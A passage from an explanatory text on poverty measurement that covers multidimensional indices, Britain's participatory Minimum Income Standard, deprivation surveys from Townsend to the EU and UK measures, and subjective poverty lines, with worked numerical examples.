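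Stable rankings also don't guarantee that the same people are counted as poor. If living standards get half the weight, each of the six items counts for 1/12 and each health or education indicator for 1/8. Carmen's score rises to 5/12, so she is now counted as poor, while Asha's falls to 1/4, so she no longer is. The headcount ratio is still 0.5, so a government comparing regions might not notice the change, even though it matters to a family applying for help.

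The choice of k raises similar problems. Alkire and Foster tested it on a survey of 45,884 American adults from 2004. They used four equally weighted deprivations: an income below the official poverty line, fair or poor health, no health insurance, and no high school diploma. The index for each group depends on how many of the four a person must have to be poor:

| Group | One or more | Two or more | Three or more | All four |
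|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.303 | 0.229 | 0.101 | 0.014 |
| African American | 0.193 | 0.122 | 0.049 | 0.006 |
| White | 0.102 | 0.050 | 0.015 | 0.001 |

The groups rank in the same order at every cutoff, the kind of agreement Foster and Shorrocks looked for with income lines, so the data show which group is worst off. The size of the gap, however, depends on the cutoff. The index for Hispanic Americans is three times that for white Americans when one deprivation is enough to count someone as poor, and ten times when all four are required.

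Alkire and Foster suggest that k could reflect a judgement about how many deprivations are tolerable. If each one were a serious violation of human rights, a single deprivation should be enough to count someone as poor. They also suggest that a government could choose k to fit its budget. In an illustration with six equally weighted deprivations, 55% of people have two or more, 25% have four or more and 15% have five or more. A government that can afford to help a quarter of the population could set k at four. This is a sensible way to decide who gets help first, but the result shouldn't be called the number of poor people, since a budget cut would then lower the poverty figure.

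### National indices

National governments can choose their own indicators and weights. India's national MPI adds bank accounts and maternal health to the global MPI's indicators, and the government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, used it to estimate that 135 million Indians left poverty between 2015–16 and 2019–21. Krishnan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) caution in *Assumptions Matter* that the indicators, weights and cutoff behind such figures are all subjective choices.

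Mexico based its choices on legal guidelines. According to Alkire, these required a balance between economic and social progress and treated reaching a certain level in each social dimension as a human right. She and Foster showed that these principles, along with assumptions about the accuracy of the data, were enough to determine the weights and identify the poor. Under the resulting measure, people are poor if their income is below a poverty line and they lack at least one of six social rights: education, health care, social security, decent housing, basic household services and adequate food. They are extremely poor if they lack three or more of these rights and couldn't afford an adequate diet even if they spent all their income on food.

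In 2013 Mexico's Congress amended the Fiscal Coordination Law so that this measure helps determine how much each state gets from a federal fund for local infrastructure, such as water pipes and drains. The formula divides 80% of any growth in the fund above its 2013 level according to the number of extremely poor people in each state multiplied by the average number of rights they lack. A state with 300,000 extremely poor people who lack four rights each gets the same share of that money as a state with 400,000 who lack three each. If the formula used only the number of extremely poor people, the first state would get a quarter less than the second.

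## What happens when ordinary people draw up the minimum budget?

Experts and officials chose the indicators and weights in the global MPI. The basic-needs movement wanted ordinary people to help make such choices but said little about how. For Britain's Minimum Income Standard (MIS), groups of members of the public agree, item by item, on what a household must be able to buy, and researchers price the list. Loughborough University has run the research since 2008 with funding from the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a charity founded by Seebohm Rowntree's father.

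Researchers call a priced list of this kind a reference budget, or budget standard. Rowntree chose the contents of his York budget himself, and many modern reference budgets still rely mainly on experts. One set of European budgets, for example, starts from Doyal and Gough's theory of need. The idea of leaving the decisions to citizens came from Robert Walker, who argued in 1987 that survey respondents have to give instant answers about necessities, a subject they have rarely thought about. He wanted people to discuss the question until they reached an informed consensus.

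### How the groups reach a budget

Eight preliminary groups first discussed in general terms what a minimum should cover. The researchers turned these discussions into a definition that every later group has used, as Davis, Hirsch and Padley describe in *The minimum income standard as a benchmark of a 'participatory social minimum'*. A minimum includes food, clothes and shelter, but also whatever people need to have "the opportunities and choices necessary to participate in society".

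Separate groups of parents, pensioners and working-age adults without children each decide what households like theirs need. Each group includes people with different incomes. Researchers in New Zealand, Canada and Belgium had recruited only people on low incomes, reasoning that they know best what a modest life requires. The British team worried that such groups would describe how people get by on little money, rather than what anyone should have.

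Participants discuss an invented person whose income they aren't told. They imagine walking through that person's home room by room, then consider life outside it. For each item they decide the quantity and quality, where to buy it and how long it should last. A washing machine that costs £260 and lasts ten years, for example, would add 50p a week to the budget.

Experts help when everyday knowledge isn't enough. An energy specialist calculates the fuel needed to keep the chosen home warm. A nutritionist turns the groups' typical meals into a weekly menu and checks it against health guidelines. Any suggested changes go to later groups, which make the final decision.

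New participants in other towns then check the lists. Some parents thought a tumble dryer was a luxury and others disagreed, so they discussed how large a family had to be to need one. Groups have consistently decided on three children as the threshold. Another group couldn't agree on whether teenagers needed to go on school trips abroad. The researchers put both arguments to a later group, which decided that trips related to the curriculum and an end-of-year outing in the UK were enough.

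Every four years, most recently in 2024, new groups draw up all the lists from scratch in what the researchers call a rebase. Two years after each rebase, other groups review the existing lists, and in odd-numbered years the researchers only adjust the budgets for inflation. In a review, an item changes only if the group gives a clear rationale and reaches consensus. Otherwise it stays and only its price is updated. This rule prevents one forceful participant from rewriting the budget, but it also favours existing items, so a landline would stay in the pensioners' budget even if half the group thought they no longer needed one.

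### The 2026 budgets

For the latest review, 13 groups of seven to nine people met between October 2025 and February 2026. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *A Minimum Income Standard for the United Kingdom in 2026* (2026) puts the weekly budget for a single working-age adult at £483.32. The table shows this budget and two family budgets, rounded to the nearest pound. Each family has one child aged two to four and one at primary school.

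| Weekly budget | Single adult | Lone parent, two children | Couple, two children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | £137 | £184 | £184 |
| Food and alcohol at home | £88 | £159 | £225 |
| Fuel, water, Council Tax, insurance and other housing costs | £65 | £102 | £114 |
| Social and cultural participation | £64 | £146 | £180 |
| Travel | £48 | £96 | £130 |
| Personal goods and services, including health | £46 | £89 | £118 |
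| Household goods and services | £21 | £54 | £44 |
| Clothing | £15 | £36 | £50 |
| Childcare | none | £272 | £265 |
| Total | £483 | £1,138 | £1,310 |

The single adult has a one-bedroom flat and a bus pass but no car. The budget covers a cheap gym membership, a meal out each month, two takeaways and an off-peak holiday by the sea. In 2026 the groups added a streaming service with adverts, at £5.99 a month, partly because people talk about what they watch. One woman in Norwich had felt left out because she hadn't seen *Stranger Things*. The total is about six times the cost of food eaten at home, compared with 1.7 times in Rowntree's budget.

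The researchers also calculate how much each household would have to earn before tax to afford its budget, given the benefits it could claim. They work out how much of the budget benefits and the legal minimum wage would cover. The percentages below compare what a household has left after paying for housing and childcare with the cost of everything else in its budget.

| Household | Earnings needed per year | Covered by full-time work on the minimum wage | Covered by out-of-work benefits |
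|---|---|---|---|
| Single adult | £31,500 | 73% | 24% |
| Couple without children | £44,800 | 112% | 24% |
| Lone parent, two children | £67,600 | 67% | 36% |
| Couple, two children | £77,400 | 80% | 28% |

A single adult on out-of-work benefits has less than £80 a week for goods and services that cost about £323. Someone working full time on the minimum wage of £12.71 an hour earns £24,853 a year, nearly £7,000 less than the standard requires. When a lone parent moves from half-time to full-time work, her income rises only from 59% of the standard to 67%, because she loses benefits as her earnings rise and has to pay for more childcare.

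Employers can gain accreditation by paying a voluntary Living Wage, which is separate from the government's legal minimum, the National Living Wage. The people who set the voluntary rate use the MIS budgets to calculate it, but no single rate can fit all of them. For a 37.5-hour week, the earnings in the table work out at about £11.50 an hour for each member of a childless couple, £16 for a single adult, £20 for each parent in a couple and £35 for a lone parent. A rate in the middle gives the childless couple more than their minimum but leaves the lone parent dependent on benefits.

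### From social housing to private renting

Since 2008 the groups had assumed that families and pensioners lived in social housing, which councils and housing associations let at regulated rents. In 2026 they still considered social housing good enough, but no longer believed that a household in need could get it within a reasonable time. A father in Cardiff with a disabled son had been told to expect to wait at least eight years. In England outside London, the expected wait for a home with three or more bedrooms ranged from 0.7 years in Tonbridge and Malling to 75.5 years in Mansfield. The groups therefore assumed that families and pensioners rented privately, as groups of working-age adults without children had done for themselves in 2014.

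This raised the rent in the family budgets by 50.1% and in the pensioner couple's budget by 34.3%. In social housing, a lone parent with two children would need to earn £59,800 rather than £67,600. This gap is much larger than the difference in rent, which is about £2,900 a year, because tax and the withdrawal of benefits take a large part of each extra pound earned.

The share of the lone parent's budget covered by out-of-work benefits fell from 43% in 2025 to 36% in 2026. It would have risen slightly, to 44%, if the groups had kept her in social housing. The fall therefore comes from the new assumption that she rents privately, and a family that already had a council home was no worse off. More pensioners live in social housing than rent privately, so the new budget overstates what many of them need. The researchers publish results for both kinds of housing, and a fair judgement of a change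 in benefits uses the same kind in both years.

The groups were right to make the change if the budget is for someone who has to find a home now. In Doyal and Gough's terms, the need for a safe, warm home is the same, but its cheapest satisfier is no longer available. The standard can also fall when public provision improves. In 2008 pensioners got free bus travel, worth nearly 10% of a single pensioner's budget excluding rent and Council Tax, so the budget no longer included bus fares. A line set at 60% of median income doesn't reflect either change. With MIS, a government can bring people up to the standard by building homes as well as by raising their incomes.

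However, the families' minimum became more expensive without becoming better. Participants complained of mould, slow repairs and landlords who sell up, and they valued the security of a social tenancy even though they took it out of the budget. A standard based on what is available can also fall as conditions get worse. If self-contained flats became as hard to find as council houses, a future group might decide that a room in a shared house was the realistic minimum, which would lower the budget. Streeten and his colleagues saw the same danger in defining poverty by what is customary.

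The groups have no fixed rule for when a service counts as unavailable. Participants described long waits for public dentistry and practices that refused new patients, yet they kept public dental charges in the budget. For treatments such as physiotherapy and counselling, which also have long waits, the 2024 groups budgeted £200 a year for working-age adults to pay for private sessions while they wait. The 2026 groups extended this to pensioners.

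### Ireland and Singapore

Researchers have used similar methods in France, Japan, Mexico and several other countries. Ireland's version, the Minimum Essential Standard of Living (MESL), dates from 2004 and is also based on what focus groups say people need to live with dignity. It covers household types that make up 85% of Irish households, according to the Vincentian MESL Research Centre's *MESL 2026* (2026). The centre reviews each list of needs only every six years, so its budgets respond more slowly than Britain's to changes in how people live.

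In Ireland, the minimum budget cost 3.8% more in 2026 than a year earlier and 23.6% more than in 2020, according to *Ahead of Budget 2027, MESL 2026 Report shows essential living costs up* (2026) by SVP, the charity that runs the Vincentian MESL Research Centre. The centre's *Pre Budget 2027 Submission* (2026) found that welfare payments were adequate in only a fifth of the cases it examined, although many of the main payments covered more of the cost than in previous years. The Irish government doesn't guarantee this minimum, but its Department of Social Protection helps to fund the research.

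Singapore's government rejected the results of a similar exercise. In a 2021 study, focus groups there produced a budget of S$6,426 a month for a couple with two school-age children. In the parliamentary question *Discrepancy Between Minimum Income Standard Stated in Report and in ComCare's Long-Term*, opposition member Lim (2023) asked why a family of four on long-term public assistance received only S$1,930. The minister replied that the budget included more than the basic needs the assistance was meant to cover.

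Singapore Ministry of Finance's *MOF's Statement in response to Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's* (2021) had already objected that the participants' views might not reflect the circumstances of poorer families, because most had some education beyond secondary school and 15% lived in private property. It also objected that the budgets included perfume, jewellery and overseas holidays. After the researchers updated the figures for inflation, Singapore Ministry of Finance's *Joint MOF-MOM-MSF Response to the Minimum Income Standards 2023 Study on Household* (2023) added that the budget came to about S$1,680 per person, while the average family with children spent S$1,650.

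In *How minimum income standards can help us build a more inclusive society*, Teo and Ng (2023) replied for the research team to critics who called the standard too high. They wrote that it is for everyone, not just the poor, and that these critics would probably find it well below their own standard of living. Their reply gives a good reason to include better-off participants, but it doesn't explain why a minimum should cost as much as an average family spends.

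Schooling may be part of the explanation. In an essay in the Singapore magazine Karyawan, the researchers report that parents readily agreed that private tuition was a need, because children without it would fall behind. Participants also included a university degree, since many jobs now require one. But tuition helps a child partly by putting her ahead of other children, so if every child had two hours a week, parents would have the same reason to ask for three. A minimum that includes the cost of keeping up can therefore rise with average spending, even if no child gains an advantage. The groups did leave out some things people wanted, including air-conditioning, which they discussed at length.

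### Small groups and pressure to agree

Britain's 2026 review relied on roughly a hundred people, far too few for a representative survey, but Davis and colleagues say the method doesn't try to average opinions. Later groups test each decision, and more than 160 groups have taken part since 2008. The researchers also compared the single-adult budgets that different groups drew up from scratch in 2008 and 2014. After inflation, the 2014 budget was only 2.5% cheaper. For most families with children, the change between 2008 and 2016 ranged from a 4% fall to a 3% rise, even though the groups had added a car.

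Those results make it unlikely that the total depends much on who happens to attend. They are less informative about the researchers' influence, since the same team supplied the definition and led participants through the imaginary home each time. When facilitators encouraged groups to list toiletries one by one instead of estimating a total, the amount for personal goods went up for no other apparent reason. To limit their influence, two researchers analyse each discussion from transcripts, and facilitators write decisions on a flipchart so that participants can object. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully eliminate the risk. A comparison with budgets from an independent team would be a stronger test.

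The funder, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, also called for rent controls in *Difficulty accessing socially rented homes means some families need close to £8,000*, Loughborough University's press release about the 2026 results. This is another reason to want an outside check, though it doesn't mean that anyone steered the groups, whose complaints about waiting lists fit the published figures.

A group may also agree less than it seems to. The researchers use "consensus" to mean general agreement, not unanimity, and they know that loud participants can sway a discussion. In Bristol, one man suggested that hair braiding was a luxury. Two women disagreed, one of them because her children needed it, and the money for it stayed in the budget. The man may have been persuaded, or he may just have stopped arguing. Passing unresolved disputes to a new group helps only if people voice their disagreement.

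### Who falls below the standard

Many working households fall below the standard. Loughborough University's *Families with children in London can no longer count on having access* puts 41% of Londoners below it, including people in households where no one works. If a government treated everyone below the line as needing help equally urgently, it could pay for some people's streaming subscriptions while others were short of food.

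The researchers answer that MIS isn't a poverty line, since they never asked the groups to define poverty. Davis and colleagues call it a "beacon" that shows the direction policy should move in. Nearly all households with less than 60% of median income fall below MIS, but so do many others. Using it as a beacon is sensible, although this gives up part of a threshold's purpose. An office with a limited budget still has to decide whom to help first, and the share of the standard that each household reaches is more useful for that than a count of everyone below it.

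For some people, though, the budget is too low, because it assumes reasonably good health and leaves out the cost of adapting a home, extra heating or paid care. Sen's wheelchair user could have the full £483.32 a week and still fall short of the life the groups described. Because the budget omits these costs, the researchers leave disability benefits out of their comparisons. They also say that an income above the standard doesn't guarantee an acceptable life. They have made separate estimates for some conditions, and Loughborough University's *Minimum Income Standards* lists studies of people with sight loss and families with an autistic child.

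## Can a survey show which things nobody should have to lack?

A family whose income is above the Minimum Income Standard may still go without heating because of debts or the cost of a disability. Researchers can find such families by asking people directly what they lack, and the European Union and the UK government now publish statistics based on such surveys. Survey designers have to decide when lacking something counts as hardship, since many people without a car or television don't want one.

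### Townsend's index and Piachaud's objection

For a British survey in 1968–69, the sociologist Peter Townsend, who judged poverty by a society's customs, drew up sixty indicators of how people live. They covered diet, clothing, fuel, housing and other areas, according to *Deprivation and poverty*, on the website of the later Poverty and Social Exclusion project (PSE UK). In *Poverty in the United Kingdom* (1979), he combined twelve of them into a deprivation index and looked for an income below which people's scores rose sharply.

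Suppose families on £60, £50 and £40 a week lack an average of 2, 2.5 and 3 of the twelve items, but families on £30 lack six. Townsend would put the poverty line between £30 and £40, where the number lacked jumps. He thought that families above the line respond to having less money by living a little more cheaply, while families below it drop out of ordinary social life. If such a break exists, researchers can find the line by observing how people live rather than choosing it themselves.

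The economist David Piachaud objected in 1981 that some of these "deprivations" were matters of taste. One item was going without a cooked breakfast, so a banker who preferred coffee and toast scored the same on it as a pensioner who couldn't afford eggs. Piachaud also pointed out that many people on low incomes had few deprivations, while some with incomes far above Townsend's line had several. Because the index counts differences in taste along with poverty, it can't show where poverty begins. *Poverty and Social Exclusion in the UK*, a book on the later surveys, adds that lacking what most people have doesn't in itself make someone's life worse.

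### The 1983 survey

London Weekend Television commissioned a survey, *Breadline Britain*, that tried to distinguish people who couldn't afford an item from people who didn't want it. Mack and Lansley (1985), in *Poor Britain*, defined deprivation as "an enforced lack of socially perceived necessities", where "enforced" means that the person can't afford the item. The public would decide which items were necessary, and respondents would say why they lacked an item.

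The polling company MORI first held discussions with groups of low-paid, unemployed, elderly and middle-income people. The researchers then settled on 35 items, leaving out things almost everyone has, such as salt, and things few people would miss, such as pocket calculators. They specified almost nothing about quality, so a family with a threadbare carpet was counted as having a carpet.

Respondents sorted cards into two boxes. One was for things that all adults should be able to afford and shouldn't have to do without, and the other was for things that were merely desirable. An item counted as a necessity if more than half of respondents put it in the first box, and 26 of the 35 items qualified.

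| Item | Share calling it a necessity in 1983 |
|---|---|
| Heating for living areas | 97% |
| Damp-free home | 96% |
| Warm waterproof coat | 87% |
| Refrigerator | 77% |
| Celebrations on special occasions | 69% |
| Washing machine | 67% |
| New, not second-hand, clothes | 64% |
| One week's holiday a year | 63% |
| Television | 51% |
| "Best outfit" for special occasions | 48% |
| Telephone | 43% |
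| Car | 22% |
| Packet of cigarettes every other day | 14% |

The survey then asked people whether they had each item themselves. They could say that they had it and couldn't do without it, had it but could do without it, didn't have it and didn't want it, or didn't have it and couldn't afford it. Only the last answer counted as deprivation. Mack and Lansley classed people as poor if they couldn't afford three or more of the necessities, and 14% of the population met that definition.

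The public's list was far more generous than Rowntree's budget for York, which had no money for a bus fare. In 1983, 88% of respondents thought people needed to be able to afford public transport. Some things had become necessary because most people already had them. Elderly people living alone told the researchers that they had once managed without a refrigerator, but shops now rarely sold perishable food in small quantities. Other items, such as celebrations and carpets, were on the list simply because they make life better.

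Mack and Lansley acknowledged that any cut-off for public support is somewhat arbitrary, but thought a simple majority was as fair as any. If they had required two-thirds support, only 17 items would have qualified, and the holiday and new clothes would have dropped out. At 85%, the list would have shrunk to seven: heating, an indoor toilet, a damp-free home, a bath, beds for everyone, public transport and a warm coat.

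Majority support for each item also doesn't mean that a majority supports the whole list. Mack and Lansley expected most people to disagree with one or two of the 26 necessities, but their percentages imply that the average respondent rejected nearly seven. Respondents widely agreed that a minimum should cover more than survival, but agreed less on what else it should cover.

### What changed by 2012

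Researchers repeated the exercise in 1990, 1999 and 2012. For the 2012 Poverty and Social Exclusion survey, they discussed possible items with focus groups and then tested 46 for adults and 30 for children. Majorities judged 25 of the adult items and 24 of the children's to be necessities, according to PSE UK's *What do we think we need?* The sample was 1,447 adults, according to PSE UK's *Attitudes to adult necessities, UK, 2012*. Even with random sampling, the margin of error near 50% would be about two and a half percentage points either way, so an item with 51% support in the survey might not have majority support among all adults.

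The telephone became a necessity over this period, with support rising from 43% in 1983 to 56% in 1990 and 77% in 2012. PSE UK's *Trends in attitudes to necessities 1983 to 2012* notes that such goods had become much cheaper and more common, so people may have come to expect more or may have found it harder to manage without them. A week's holiday and yearly presents for friends or family each had 63% support in 1983, but neither had a majority by 2012. The 2012 survey followed a deep recession. If people regard fewer things as necessary in hard times, this method can understate a rise in hardship, much as a relative poverty line does in a slump.

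The published poverty rate nevertheless more than doubled, from 14% in 1983 to 30% in 2012. Dunn and Saunders (2022) argue in *‘The Rise of Mass Poverty’?* that changes to the list of items contributed to the increase. According to PSE UK's *Attitudes to necessities 2012 questionnaire*, the 2012 questionnaire was designed to cover a wider range of living standards than earlier surveys. A household that can't afford a tenth of the necessities lacks two items on a list of twenty but three on a list of thirty. If the cutoff is fixed at three, the household is counted as poor only when the longer list is used.

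Adding items is reasonable when the way people live changes. A household that couldn't afford a telephone in 2012 had a problem that it might not have had in 1983. But when the lists differ, the two headline rates can't show how much hardship increased. Comparing only the items common to both surveys would give better evidence, though it would miss new needs.

### Which items to keep, and how many lacks make someone poor

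An item usually needs more than public support to get into a modern index. When Anne-Catherine Guio, David Gordon and Eric Marlier proposed a new list for the EU in 2012, they also tested each item's validity, reliability and additivity.

An item is valid if people who can't afford it also tend to show other signs of poverty, such as bad health or a low income. If people who said they couldn't afford a garden were as healthy and well paid as everyone else, the item would probably be measuring something other than poverty, such as living in an expensive city.

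Reliability means that the items belong together, so that another selection of similar items would rank people in much the same way. A common measure is Cronbach's alpha, which in its standardised form is

α = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. With 13 items and an average correlation of 0.3, alpha is 0.85. If the average correlation is only 0.1, alpha falls to 0.59, below the 0.7 that researchers usually want. They can then recalculate alpha without each item in turn and consider dropping any whose removal raises it.

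Additivity means that someone who lacks two items is worse off than someone who lacks only one of them. Suppose people who can't afford a warm coat have an average income of £400 a week, and people who can't afford to replace broken furniture average £420. If people who can afford neither average £300, it makes sense to count both items. If they also average about £400, the second item adds little information, and counting it exaggerates how much worse off they are than people who lack only one.

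These tests can remove weak indicators, but they can't establish that an item is necessary. Without the public vote, a luxury such as a yacht could enter the index by passing all three, since people who can't afford one have lower incomes than those who can.

Researchers then need a cutoff for the number of lacks. The Poverty and Social Exclusion researchers look for the one that splits the population into two groups, with incomes as different as possible between the groups and as similar as possible within each. The table gives average weekly incomes in two imaginary countries, with equal numbers of people in each row.

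| Number of lacks | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| None | £620 | £600 |
| One | £580 | £540 |
| Two | £540 | £480 |
| Three | £330 | £420 |
| Four | £310 | £360 |
| Five | £290 | £300 |

In country A, a cutoff of three accounts for 96% of the variation between the six averages, compared with 64% for a cutoff of two and 56% for a cutoff of four. People with three lacks are clearly more like those with five than those with two. In country B, income falls by the same £60 with each additional lack, so there is no break. A cutoff of three is still the best, at 77%, with two and four close behind at 69%. The procedure always produces a cutoff, whether or not people's lives change sharply at that point.

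Mack and Lansley had already argued against relying on a break of this kind. They wrote that people could be in poverty even if there was no income threshold below which deprivation rose disproportionately. They were right, but somebody then has to judge how many necessities a person can lack before counting as poor.

### The European and British measures

The EU and the UK both use lists of 13 items, but with different contents and cutoffs.

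| | EU severe material and social deprivation | UK deep material poverty |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | People of all ages in private households | Children |
| Household items | Meeting unexpected expenses; a week's holiday; avoiding arrears; meat, fish or a vegetarian equivalent every second day; a warm home; a car or van; replacing worn-out furniture | Paying regular bills; saving for unexpected expenses; replacing or repairing appliances; a home in good repair; a warm home; a damp-free home; reliable transport; working heating, electrics, plumbing and drains |
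| Personal items | Internet; replacing worn-out clothes; two pairs of shoes; a little spending money each week; regular leisure activities; seeing friends or family for a drink or meal each month | A place to do homework; three meals a day; fresh fruit or vegetables daily; comfortable clothes; enough toys, games and outdoor equipment |
| Cutoff | Seven lacks | Four lacks |
| Latest rate | 6.3% (2025) | 13% (2024/25) |

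The EU also has an ordinary rate of material and social deprivation, which Insee's *Material and social deprivation* (2021) explains counts people who lack at least five items. The severe rate was 6.4% in 2024 and then fell slightly, according to Eurostat's *EU severe material and social deprivation rate* (2026). It varies widely within the EU. Eurostat's *Living conditions in Europe* (2025) reports 2024 rates of 1.8% in Slovenia, 17.2% in Romania and 28% in Greece's Ionian Islands. The survey excludes people in institutions and collective households such as hostels, some of whom may lack a great deal.

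Every EU country uses the same list, so the measure works partly like an absolute line. A Romanian who can't afford seven of the items counts as severely deprived even if many of her neighbours can't afford them either. But a single list may not fit what people in each country regard as necessary. It includes a car, for example, which only 22% of British people called a necessity in 1983.

The UK government introduced its measure of deep material poverty with its Child Poverty Strategy in December 2025. Analysts started from the 22 items in an existing measure of child deprivation and kept the 13 that at least 85% of respondents regarded as necessities, according to *Deep material poverty* (2025), the government's statistical report. A child is in deep material poverty if the family lacks at least four of the 13 for financial reasons. In the year ending March 2024, two million children (14%)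 were in deep material poverty. The following year the number was 1.9 million (13%), according to *Our Children, Our Future* (2026), the strategy's baseline report.

The high bar for public support removed the internet, school trips, having friends round and an annual break away from home, which leaves the measure covering mostly food, clothing and a sound home. The government wanted to identify deeper poverty, and nearly everyone agrees that the remaining items matter. But Townsend and the 1983 respondents also regarded exclusion from social life as part of being poor. A child whose parents keep her warm and fed by giving up every outing doesn't count as deprived under this measure.

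A survey's great advantage is that it can pick up costs that income figures miss, such as those of disability. In *Deep material poverty*, 65% of the children in deep material poverty lived in a family with a disabled member, compared with 44% of children below the relative income line. The disadvantage for policy is that officials can't forecast the results. *Our Children, Our Future* projects a fall in relative low income by 2029/30 but gives no projection for deep material poverty, which also depends on savings, support from relatives and other things the government can't model.

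### Do people agree on what is necessary?

If professionals and labourers had very different ideas of what is necessary, the majority's list would be one group's opinion. The 1983 survey found fairly little sign of such a divide. Men and women gave very similar answers, and most people in every social class agreed on 23 of the 26 necessities. One of the exceptions was television, which most manual workers and people on social security thought necessary but most professionals and managers didn't. The sample was too small to compare ethnic groups.

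The University of Bristol's *Deprivation of necessities has become more widespread in Britain since 1999* reports that later British surveys also found striking agreement by age, sex, class and income about the relative importance of different items. This is good evidence that people rank items in a similar order, but weaker evidence that they agree on which ones are necessities. Two groups can both put heating first and holidays near the end but disagree about whether a holiday is a necessity. Robert Walker's objection to instant answers also applies to these surveys.

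Researchers have used the method in poorer countries too, including South Africa, Benin, Uganda and Tonga. In South Africa's 2006 survey, the items with the most support included mains electricity, a house strong enough to withstand the weather, and someone to look after you when you are very ill. A British respondent would probably agree with all of these but might not think to list the strong house. The method can therefore work in different countries, provided that people in each country help to draw up the items.

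*Necessities Laid Bare*, a review of the international evidence, finds that people everywhere see needs as shaped by their society, but not as rising in proportion to average income. If a country's average income doubles, its people may add a telephone and a washing machine to the list of necessities without thinking that the minimum now costs twice as much. This is a reason not to treat a line fixed at 60% of median income as a record of what the public regards as necessary. The review recommends publishing such relative figures alongside absolute ones.

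### Wanting less because one has less

Counting only enforced lack answers Piachaud's objection, but it relies on what people say they want. Gough's point that preferences adapt to circumstances (philosophers call these "adaptive preferences") is therefore a problem for these surveys too. A pensioner who hasn't had a holiday for twenty years may sincerely say that she doesn't want one. The survey then counts her as going without by choice, like a rich man who prefers to stay at home.

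The public vote offers some protection, because one poor person's low expectations can remove her own lack from the count but can't take holidays off the list. Researchers can look for lowered expectations by comparing people on different incomes. Suppose that 10 out of 100 well-off people say they don't want an annual holiday. Among 100 poor people, 35 say they can't afford one and 25 say they don't want one. If the two groups would have the same tastes with the same money, about 15 of those 25 have adapted, and the true number of enforced lacks is nearer 50 than 35. But the poor group may include more people who are too old or ill to enjoy travelling, so researchers need to compare people of similar age and health.

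In 2006 the Swedish sociologist Björn Halleröd found signs of such adaptation in Swedish survey data. EU figures are consistent with it but don't prove it. According to Eurostat, people aged 65 and over had the lowest rate of severe deprivation in 2025, at 4.9%. Older people may be more likely to own their homes and have savings, or they may have learned to want less. In 2024 Poland and Luxembourg had the same rate, 2.3%, although Luxembourg is much richer. Lower prices and lower expectations in Poland could each explain part of that.

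Preferences can also make people look more deprived than they are. Stephen McKay found in 2004 that many British families who said they couldn't afford some necessities owned several things that most people considered inessential. A father who buys a games console and then says he can't afford a warm coat is partly describing his priorities. But the console may have been a present, or he may have bought it before losing his job. *Deep material poverty* accepts that answers depend on people's finances and on their own ideas of affordability and necessity.

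Both problems are smaller for the most basic items. Hardly anyone prefers a damp bedroom or gets so used to hunger that they stop wanting three meals a day, so a researcher could count the people who lack a dry bedroom or regular meals without asking whether they want them. Tastes differ on holidays, hobbies and evenings with friends, so the researcher would still have to ask about those.

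## Can the line be found by asking people how much income is enough?

To count enforced lacks, researchers need a list of necessities and a cutoff. They can set a poverty line more directly by asking people how much money their household needs. Economists call the result a subjective poverty line and defend it by arguing that people are the best judges of their own situation. But people on different incomes give very different answers, so researchers need a rule for turning thousands of answers into one line.

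### The minimum income question

Until 2020, interviewers for the EU's annual survey of income and living conditions asked people for the very lowest monthly income, after tax, with which their household could make ends meet. This is the minimum income question. Goedhart, Halberstadt and colleagues (1977), who introduced the method in *The Poverty Line*, put a similar question to heads of families and found that those with higher incomes or larger families named higher sums. Taking the average answer would therefore make the line depend on how many rich people were in the sample. They instead estimated how the answers varied with income and family size:

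ln m = a + b ln y + c ln s

Here m is the minimum a person names, y is the family's actual income, s is the number of people in it, and ln is the natural logarithm. If b is 0.5, someone with 10% more income names a minimum about 5% higher. Among families of the same size the last term is constant, so we can fold it into a:

ln m = a + b ln y

The poverty line, y\*, is the income at which the minimum people name equals the income they have. Putting y\* in place of both m and y gives

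ln y\* = a + b ln y\*, so ln y\* = a / (1 − b).

If a is 3.5 and b is 0.5, ln y\* is 7 and the line is about 1,097 a month. With the same figures, people on five different incomes would typically name these minimums:

| Actual income | Minimum named |
|---|---|
| 500 | 740 |
| 800 | 937 |
| 1,097 | 1,097 |
| 2,000 | 1,481 |
| 4,000 | 2,094 |

People on 500 say they need more than they have but name less than the line of 1,097, while people on 4,000 say they could manage on less but name almost twice the line. According to Goedhart and colleagues, both groups misjudge the minimum because they don't live on it. Someone on 4,000 has forgotten, or never knew, how to run a household on 1,097, and someone on 500 has little experience of what the extra money would buy. Only people whose income is just enough know from experience how much that is, and the economists needed everyone's answers to identify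 that income.

This solution treats every difference between rich and poor answers as an error, but some of the differences are real. A family on 4,000 may owe 1,200 a month on its mortgage, so it couldn't get by on 1,097 without moving house. In the EU's 2019 data, subjective lines for households with a mortgage were on average about 40% higher than those for households that owned their homes outright. The people at the crossing point may also have adapted to their income, just as poorer people have, and may call it enough only because they have stopped asking for more.

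### When answers follow income too closely

The value of b determines how well the method works. If b is zero, everyone names the same sum and that sum is the line. As b approaches 1, the minimum people name rises almost in proportion to their income, and the line becomes very sensitive to small changes in the answers. Suppose everyone names a minimum 10% higher, perhaps because the interviewer words the question a little more generously. The line rises by 21% if b is 0.5, but becomes 2.6 times as high if b is 0.9. When b equals 1, everyone names the same proportion of their own income, so there is no single income at which the minimum people name equals what they have.

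The answers may also shift as a whole country gets richer. If a and b stayed the same, a general rise in real incomes would leave the line unchanged and lift people over it. But over several decades, Americans' answers to a similar question in the Gallup Poll rose in real terms along with incomes. A subjective line that officials re-estimate each year can therefore behave partly like an absolute line and partly like a relative one, without anyone having to decide the balance in advance.

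Goedhart and colleagues also used a broader question, the income evaluation question, which asks people what incomes they would consider bad, sufficient, good and so on in their circumstances. Researchers convert these labels into scores between 0 and 1 and estimate how each person's score rises with income. The Leyden poverty line is the income at which people give their own income a chosen score, such as 0.5. This method uses more information than asking people for a single amount, but the researcher or the government has to choose the score, so the public no longer decides how much is enough.

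### Asking whether consumption is adequate

A farmer who eats most of what she grows may have no clear idea of her monthly income, let alone of the lowest income she could manage on. In *Measuring Poverty Using Qualitative Perceptions Of Consumption Adequacy*, Pradhan and Ravallion (2000) therefore used surveys from Jamaica and Nepal that asked people whether their family's food, housing and clothing were adequate for its needs, rather than how much income it needed. The surveys also recorded what each family consumed, so they could estimate how much a family typically had to spend before it called its consumption adequate.

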